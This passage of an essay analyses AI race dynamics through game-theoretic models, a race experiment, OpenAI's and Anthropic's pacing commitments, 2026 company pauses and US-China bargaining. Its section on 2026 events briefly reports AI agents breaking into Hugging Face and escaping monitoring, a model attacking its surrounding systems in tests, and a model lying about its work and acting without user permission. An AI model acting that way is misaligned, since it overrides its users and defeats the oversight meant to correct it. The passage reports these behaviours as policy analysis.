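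Firms that perceive less danger therefore need to see each other's progress sooner. Faster change also shortens the critical lag: if profits, safety and danger all changed twice as quickly, firms could tolerate only half the delay. A two-month gap between finishing a model and showing it to anyone, like the one for Anthropic's Mythos, therefore matters more when progress is rapid. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside companies to track models before release.

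Information about a slowdown can also arrive late. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only once and for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past the point where, if its rival stopped level with it, it would rather stop too than pull ahead. If the news takes too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would face a rival that kept advancing, unaware that it had stopped. In the paper's example, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever about 1.2, yet the endless race is stable if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. That is a very long delay, since disaster comes after an average of one unit of racing. Moderately quick news rules out an endless race between firms that each know the other is rational.

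Faster news that a rival has stopped can do harm when trust is low. Consider two firms that each see only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expect it never to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, they can still plan to stop on the same date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be slow and risky. If news is faster than that, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof, and the plan fails. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. Between those two delays, the firms always race to disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave distrustful rivals worse off, although this example assumes very little trust.

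Monitoring can deter violations without catching every one. In Gan's example of an agreement between two countries, each gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 if the other discovers its advance in time and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or desperation, would succeed 68 percent of the time. After both sides had added chips for two years, the follower could catch up about twice as fast, so inspectors would have to be about twice as likely to discover cheating in any given month to provide the same deterrence.

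### Do people race when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people run competing companies in an online game. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each later round.

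The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose all earnings from the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent maximum, a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

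Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose safe development more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They also predicted that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices, and found no evidence of this. They then explored other explanations, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

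The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant chose unsafe development. In a simple model, the odds of that choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. In the most detailed model, among participants who had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, but only when both players had just chosen safe development. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when Fernández Domingos and Han left out participants' first-round choices. In the models without interaction terms, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose unsafe development.

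The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless. Copying is close to the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a player who expects to be copied has a reason to stay safe. But the game left out the shared danger that makes firms in the model want to pace themselves. A setback in the game directly hurt only the player who suffered it.

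### Why other models predict a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion: the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals race. In the model, the first player to deploy AGI wins a prize V and pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the second player gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

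deploying first: πV - (1 - π)D - I

letting the rival deploy first: -(1 - π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever player deploys, so it does not affect a player's choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, a catastrophe would cost each player 200, and the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth -60 and letting the rival do so is worth -100, so the player deploys even though it expects a loss. It would do the same for any prize above 20, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 220. Tan calls the range from 20 to 220 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would extend from 20 to 420.

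Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If waiting led the rival to wait as well, waiting would be worth 0 for the moment instead of -100, which beats deploying at -60. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both hold back, which is why greater danger favours restraint in their model but not in Tan's. Tan's model best fits the last stage of a race, when a rival is ready to deploy and there is no time to see how it responds, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits an earlier stage, when each side can still match the other's speed.

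Tan also finds that a verified lead can interrupt the race. If monitoring confirms that the follower cannot deploy for a long time, the leader can wait until its system is safer. But later, the same monitoring may show the follower that the leader is almost ready, and the follower may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example, the second player would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize before the rivals would wait as long as is best for them jointly.

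A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to race. Suppose it gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. Letting the rival go first is then worth -120 to it, while deploying its own system is worth -110 even if that system has no commercial value, so it prefers to deploy. This belief can make a race worse, particularly if both sides hold it.

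*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could slow a race between three companies. The race begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of finishing earlier, including a better chance of commercial leadership, but considers only part of the danger its speed creates.

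| | Compute used to make AI more capable | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06%, and its rivals respond | 35% at the two rivals | Differs between companies | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The best common rule for the companies' joint profits | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

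Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that companies would spend half their compute on capabilities. The model therefore assumes that companies race this fast. Under that assumption, a company that slows alone achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

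Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. But in Gan's model a company chooses one research share for the whole race, so it cannot slow down on condition that its rivals do the same. Gan acknowledges that the result could change if companies could observe leads and respond to them, a possibility that Fudenberg and Koh examine.

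Stating the two cutoffs as monthly rates helps show which case a real company might be in. Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress adds 10 percent a month to its profits, its rival's progress takes away 5 percent, and the safe pace is half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 2.5 and 5 percent a month. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of about 7.7 percent a month, which is above both cutoffs, so a leader would slow down alone. Gan also considers a 25 percent chance, which averages 1.6 percent a month. That is below both cutoffs, so even mutual pacing fails.

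Rivals who disagree about the danger may therefore be unable to hold each other to a safe pace, even if each can see everything the other does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If one firm believes the higher figure and the other believes the lower one, the second will race even if the first threatens to race in return. Evidence that convinced the second firm of the higher figure could do more to restrain it than better monitoring.

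### Safety effort, more rivals and theft

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. If firms moved researchers and chips to safety work when they slowed down, safety would advance faster, which would make pacing more attractive. If they neglected safety while racing, the race would be more dangerous, and they would have another reason to avoid it. The model may therefore underestimate how easily firms could sustain a safe pace.

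Extra safety work can also encourage a race. When Gan raises the share of compute that every company uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but it falls to 4 percent if the companies also share a speed limit. An agreement on safety audits without a speed limit, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, doesn't remove this incentive to speed up.

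The two models give different results for safety work because they make different assumptions about what it does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress raises the highest speed at which firms face no danger, so they give up less by keeping to a safe pace. In Gan's, safety work makes dangerous systems somewhat less dangerous, so companies have less to fear from going fast. Better monitoring of a model that might still misbehave is probably closer to Gan's case, while a method that reliably prevented misbehaviour would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's.

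Adding competitors makes restraint harder in most of these models. In Gan's calibration, the risk is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Fudenberg and Koh say their argument about firms that can stop only once extends to any number of firms, as long as everyone sees immediately when one stops. With six companies, though, each must watch five others, and a single company that hides its progress or doubts the danger can restart the race.

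The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also cannot copy or steal from each other. Copying would make a secret lead less valuable, because the lead would not last. In Gan's scenario for two countries, ideas that spread from the leader close about 11 percent of the capability gap each month, which would halve a secret lead in about six and a half months. Copying would also shorten the leader's wait for the follower to catch up. Both effects make pacing easier to sustain.

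But a follower that catches up by copying may not have copied the leader's safety work. This does no harm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because only the more advanced firm creates danger. In Gan's scenario for two countries, the follower can also cause a catastrophe, and it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but the chance is still 79 percent if the follower goes on to complete its own development. A leader that keeps to a safe pace and finishes first gains little if a less careful follower later reaches the same level.

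## Company promises to slow down that depend on being ahead

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace without promising anything, because each expects that speeding up would make the other race. Real AI companies have also made written promises to hold back. Several of these apply only when the company is in a particular position relative to its rivals, so whether it has to wait can change from month to month.

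### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. It feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

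This is a follower's promise, since it applies only if OpenAI is behind. It could still make the leader more careful. Suppose three teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model have skills of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.4. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the second team withdraws, the gap to the nearest competitor doubles and the leader can choose complete safety. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, citing the clause as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

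OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough, and close enough to AGI, for OpenAI to help it. The clause also applies only if the rival gets close before OpenAI does. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI described that model as meaningfully approximating AGI. A company that believes it is close to AGI can easily conclude that no rival qualifies.

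The clause's current status is unclear. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that leaves the clause out (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He does not say what would trigger such a period or mention stepping aside. But he does not withdraw the Charter either, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June.

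### Clauses that loosen when rivals do not follow

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

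These conditions depend on what a rival does and do not mention a lead, but a lead affects whether they can apply. A rival can trigger OpenAI's clause at the Critical level only by having a Critical system itself, and by then OpenAI has lost its lead in that capability.

Requiring a company to stay more protective than its rival limits how far its standards can fall. If two equally careful companies both followed this rule, neither could relax first. A single careless company could still lead the others to lower their standards to just above its own.

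In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision, although its new model Astra might already have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, but does not say what will happen to the clause about rivals.

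Anthropic's original promise was stronger. The company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside the company.

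Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company lists safety measures for the whole industry there, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

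Two promises to delay remain, in an appendix about competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

| Promise | When it applies | What the company promises | Does it depend on a lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | To stop competing and help the rival | Yes, OpenAI must be behind |
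| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Adequate safeguards, which OpenAI may lower if a rival's are weaker | Not in its wording |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | A model could cause a catastrophe | No training or release without adequate protection | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy, when in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, the promise ends when the lead does |
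| Anthropic, 2026 policy, when rivals are careful | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case | To delay until its own safety matches theirs | No, but it needs every such rival to be careful |

Anthropic's promise to slow down when it is ahead is harder to trigger than to end. It takes effect only if the company has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". Companies often keep their best models unreleased for months, so clear evidence about rivals may be rare, and when Anthropic is unsure about them, the terms favour continuing development.

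Even when the promise applies, the delay may be short. If Anthropic is three months ahead of an equally fast competitor and does not consider a one-month lead significant, it has to delay for at most two months. It has made no promise to delay if it is level with or behind a careless competitor, though it writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members own no shares in the company, must explicitly approve.

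These promises could become relevant soon. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had reached about 1.9 times its earlier speed, which is close to the doubling in the policy. But the doubling in the policy is relative to the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to its research.

### Two readings of a conditional promise

On one reading, these clauses are a realistic refusal to stop alone. A company that does so soon loses its place, possibly to a less careful competitor, along with some of its ability to study the most advanced models and influence the rest of the industry. A promise is also worth little if the company will have good reason to break it, so a narrower promise that it will keep may be more useful to rivals and governments than a broad one that it will withdraw under pressure. Anthropic abandoned its old promise because it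 expected to regret keeping it, as Powell's theory would predict. Its new policy acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen.

On the other reading, the promise stops applying when it is most needed. A company with a comfortable lead has room to be careful even without a promise. The danger is greatest when several companies approach the safety threshold together, when none of them has a significant lead. If every company adopted Anthropic's promise to wait while ahead, two companies that were level could race to a catastrophe without either breaking its promise.

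The second criticism applies more to some conditions than to others. When both racing and pacing are stable, a promise to hold back as long as rivals do can help companies move from racing to pacing. A promise to hold back only while ahead cannot do this, because it frees the leader to speed up once a follower catches up, which gives the follower no reason to slow down. Anthropic's promise about careful rivals is closer to the first kind, but it commits the company to match their safety measures, not their speed, and it is suspended if even one competitor is careless.

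### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down first. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

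OpenAI's new model, Astra, did behave more safely in testing. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests based on the break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for the improvement, so the few weeks of delay probably explain only part of it.

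Anthropic did not join the pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI began releasing Astra to businesses on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. OpenAI evidently stayed near the front despite the delay.

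On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October (Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). The model was better than its predecessor at long tasks and at writing, but Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was also more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. If OpenAI had a lead at the time, it was probably small. By December its best model was three points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index.

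On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay on his website that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's files better and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The delay affects pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, and customers can keep using the existing ones.

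Anthropic was slightly ahead when it made this choice, though Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, a rival that continues development during those six weeks will end them with models that can handle tasks about 30 percent longer. Rivals have had only a few days to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace, but a company gives up much less by supporting a common pace than by matching a six-week delay.

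None of these decisions relied on a clause about leads. OpenAI's August delay followed most closely from a written rule, since its framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of those safeguards, not by what rivals were doing. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a voluntary decision to set a higher standard. The companies therefore held back when their competitor clauses would not have required it.

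The companies also had self-interested reasons for these decisions. Better protection for a model's files helps a company keep its lead, and customers don't want a model that lies about its work. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that, without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had a reputation to protect. All three decisions meant giving up weeks or a single release, and it is much harder to predict what either company would do if waiting meant falling behind permanently.

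### What could make a promise outlast a lead

Outside evaluators can make a promise easier to check. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had begun working with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators. If the same evaluators worked at several companies, they could provide the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's promises require. They could also confirm that a company was really waiting, which a competitor would want to know before slowing down too.

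An evaluator who can only report cannot stop a company. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when the company removes important passages from the public version of a highly capable model's risk report. The company asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days, but its chief executive and responsible scaling officer still make the final decision, sometimes with the approval of the board and the trust. Thirty days is a large part of a lead that lasts only a few months, so a review that begins after a model is finished may come too late to affect a race.

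Reputation gives a company some reason to keep its word even when it is no longer ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that this "Race to the Top" works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that falls behind would have less influence over its rivals just when it might want them to slow down.

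The penalty for weakening a promise may also be small. In April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, investors valued the company at $800 billion, according to Desmarais. Employees may care more than investors do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Such departures can hurt a company that depends on a few thousand skilled people, but they can also leave it with fewer employees who would object next time.

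A contract could require a company to forfeit a deposit if it were caught breaking its promise. Suppose a company could gain $1 billion by secretly exceeding an agreed pace, and an evaluator had an even chance of catching it. A deposit of more than $2 billion would make cheating unprofitable on average. The deposit would have to grow as the technology became more valuable. Companies that agreed directly with one another to limit their work might breach competition law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

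Laws can apply to every company in a country, regardless of which one is ahead. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks have served as a basis for rules in California, New York and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law holds a company to its current promises but lets it replace them with weaker ones. To comply with legal requirements, OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to them, and Anthropic also uses a separate document for duties that go beyond its scaling policy.

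Amodei now proposes a federal law that would go much further, with compulsory audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. OpenAI argues in *AI policy window* that policymakers have limited time to establish lasting safeguards, because models from around the world will increasingly approach today's frontier. But the companies do not always support binding rules in practice. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. American companies could also still resist a strict law by pointing to Chinese competitors that it would not cover.

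The White House Accord on Super Intelligence puts several rivals under the same commitments but does not make those commitments law. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The "Super Intelligence" in its name refers to all AI, which is how the administration uses the term, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

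These duties do not depend on who is ahead, and a company that carries them out does not fall behind another signatory that does the same. But the commitments are voluntary, and the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the standards. A company could meet both deadlines without slowing down. The Accord may be more useful as preparation, because auditors who already know a company's systems could later check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace.

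Companies could also make promises before anyone knows who will win. The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, under which the winner gives away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set it out in 2020, and Bova and colleagues added it to the race model.

A simple calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose every company signs, exactly one of them wins, and the winner donates an amount D. A company with probability p of winning expects to pay pD. It also benefits from the donation, which takes place whoever wins. If it values a donated dollar at a fraction a of a dollar of its own profit, this benefit is worth aD. The company is therefore better off if everyone signs than if nobody does as long as

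a > p

If a is 0.4, three companies that each have a 33 percent chance of winning should all want the clause. If one pulls ahead and its chance rises to 60 percent, it will refuse, while the other two, with 20 percent each, will want the clause more than before.

A promise made early still needs someone who can enforce it. OpenAI wrote its promise to step aside long before anyone could know which company would be first, but eight years later nobody could hold it to that promise. A windfall clause would need a beneficiary with the right to sue, and it would still let each company choose its own speed. But companies could agree on one more easily while the leaders are only a few points apart than after one has pulled far ahead.

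## Whether a lead makes an agreement between states easier or harder

A government can set rules for its own companies but not for a rival country's. If the United States and China are to slow down together, they will probably have to agree on terms while one of them is ahead. Some Americans want to extend their country's lead first so that it can negotiate from a stronger position. Critics reply that a bigger lead would make China less willing to sign an agreement and give it less reason to trust one.

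### The case for negotiating from a lead

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 essay that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". In the essay's hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are one to two years ahead and other countries want to use them. More countries therefore join the coalition that sets the norms for AI, and the United States gains "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

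IFP, which is concerned about automated AI research, similarly argues that with a longer lead, American companies could move chips from that research to safety and security, and Washington could more easily justify asking others to do the same. It puts the present lead at about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines could raise the American compute advantage from about ten to one to more than a hundred to one, which IFP expects would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more, by an industry estimate. At best, the lead might exceed two years if most of these measures succeeded, but the theft of one model's files could undo them.

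A leader can offer restraint, chips or access to its models in exchange for an agreement. Its restraint is worth more to the follower if the leader would otherwise extend its lead. A follower that expects to lose the race anyway also gives up less by agreeing not to race.

A lead also gives the leader some protection against cheating. Suppose both sides stop work, the follower secretly resumes at the leader's old speed, and inspectors take three months to notice. A leader that was eight months ahead would still be five months ahead, but one that was two months ahead would be a month behind.

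Offering chips may be less useful in bargaining than it seems. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A state that expects its rival to use supplies as leverage has good reason to avoid depending on them. Chinese companies also had a better option than the H200. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on more advanced Nvidia chips through a cloud service in Thailand. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such access on 16 November, so Chinese interest in licensed chips may grow.

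The leader must also be willing to give something up. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A government that values its lead for its own sake will not trade it for an agreement, however much leverage it has. Anthropic's essay recommends tighter chip controls but names no concession that the United States should make in return for Chinese restraint.

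### Why the follower may prefer to wait

A follower that expects to catch up is being asked to negotiate when its position is weakest. The Soviet Union was in this situation during the negotiations over the Baruch Plan, when it hoped to have its own bomb within eighteen months.

The follower may also see the offer as a way to keep it behind. If both countries froze their chip stocks at current levels, the United States would keep nine or ten times as many chips as China. An equal ceiling would remove that lead. Either rule would limit both countries, but each country would call the one it preferred fair.

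Even good terms might not reassure the follower, because it has to worry about what the leader will do later. If the leader in the earlier example cheats for three months before inspectors notice, a follower that was eight months behind is now 11 months behind. The leader has a margin that lets it tolerate slow inspections, while the follower needs fast ones, and this difference grows with the size of the lead.

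Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is incompatible with cooperation, and that cooperation could deliver most of the benefits people expect from winning. Their argument counts against a plan to race first and negotiate later, because the rival would see the racing before it received an offer. It counts less against protecting model files better, which can lengthen a lead without speeding up anyone's development.

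Chinese officials have rejected calls to slow AI but supported talks. In mid-September the foreign ministry rebutted American companies' appeals for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic", according to the Chinese news site Guancha. On 28 September ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking with the United States about AI on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". He also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

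The September rebuttal fits a follower that suspects a trap, but it also fits a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated or dislikes foreign companies telling it how fast to go. Guo's emphasis on reciprocity and the United Nations suggests that China wants a say in writing any rules. We can't tell from these statements what China would accept in private or how far behind it believes it is.

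### One offer, three expected leads

Suppose AI will give the two countries combined benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, but racing wastes 20 of this each year. While the lead lasts, a race gives the leader 60 a year and the follower 20. Both expect that once the follower has caught up, they will sign an agreement that ends the waste and gives each 50 a year.

The leader now offers to end the race immediately. The follower would get 30 a year for all ten years and the leader 70, or 300 and 700 in total. Assume for now that each side expects the other to keep its word.

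| Expected lead | Follower's total if it waits | Leader's total if it waits | Follower's answer to the offer | Yearly share for the follower that both would prefer to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 485 | 505 | Wait | 48.5 to 49.5 |
| 2 years | 440 | 520 | Wait | 44 to 48 |
| 10 years | 200 | 600 | Sign | 20 to 40 |

The leader gains from signing in all three cases, but it gains most when its lead is short. Signing gives it 195 more than waiting if the lead will last six months, and only 100 more if it will last ten years. The follower signs only if it expects the lead to last more than about six years and eight months. With a ten-year lead, the follower, not the leader, is in a hurry to sign, and the leader can hold out for even better terms.

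A short lead still allows an agreement, but the leader has to offer nearly equal shares. The two sides also gain little by signing today when an equal agreement is six months away. But if racing for those six months carried a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroyed all later benefits, any share for the follower between 43.75 and 54.25 would be better for both sides than waiting. The original offer of 30 would still fail unless the chance of disaster reached about 39 percent.

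Disagreement about the length of the lead can prevent a deal even when the leader is generous. A leader that expects its lead to last two years will give the follower at most 48, while a follower that expects the lead to last six months will insist on at least 48.5. Shared tests of both countries' models might bring the estimates closer, although neither government would want to submit its best unreleased system.

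The commitment problem also depends on how long the lead lasts. Under a ten-year lead, the leader could later cut the follower's share from 30 towards 20, while under a short lead the follower could ask for half once it caught up. An equal agreement between equal rivals avoids both problems, as long as they stay equal.

### What changed before the arms agreements of 1972

The United States offered the Soviet Union similar deals at two points in the nuclear race. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed exploring a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of both sides' strategic nuclear weapons. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union did not take up the idea and kept building.

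In May 1972 the two countries signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of land-based and submarine-based missile launchers for five years. By then the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States had 1,054. The United States still had more bombers and roughly twice as many strategic warheads, so the two forces were nearly equal overall. The Soviet Union had refused a freeze while it was far behind and accepted one after catching up, as the arithmetic above would predict.

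The treaty on missile defence, which they signed the same day, gives some support to the argument that a lead provides leverage. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, resisted American proposals to limit such defences. In 1969 the United States decided to build a new system, and Soviet negotiators soon wanted limits. The American programme probably helped change their minds, because it could open a gap they would struggle to close. Both sides also had reason to doubt that the defences would justify their cost.

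The United States also had a lead in missiles that carry several warheads and send each to a different target. It began deploying them in 1970, and the 1972 agreement left them out. The Soviet Union deployed its own about five years later, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. The United States kept a temporary advantage but ended up facing a greater threat. Trading the advantage away would have been hard, though, because satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside.

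Satellites made the freeze on missile launchers possible because they let the United States and the Soviet Union check compliance without admitting inspectors. Both countries had been photographing each other from space since the early 1960s, and in 1972 they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Silos were large and slow to build, so satellites would have revealed a violation long before it changed the military balance.

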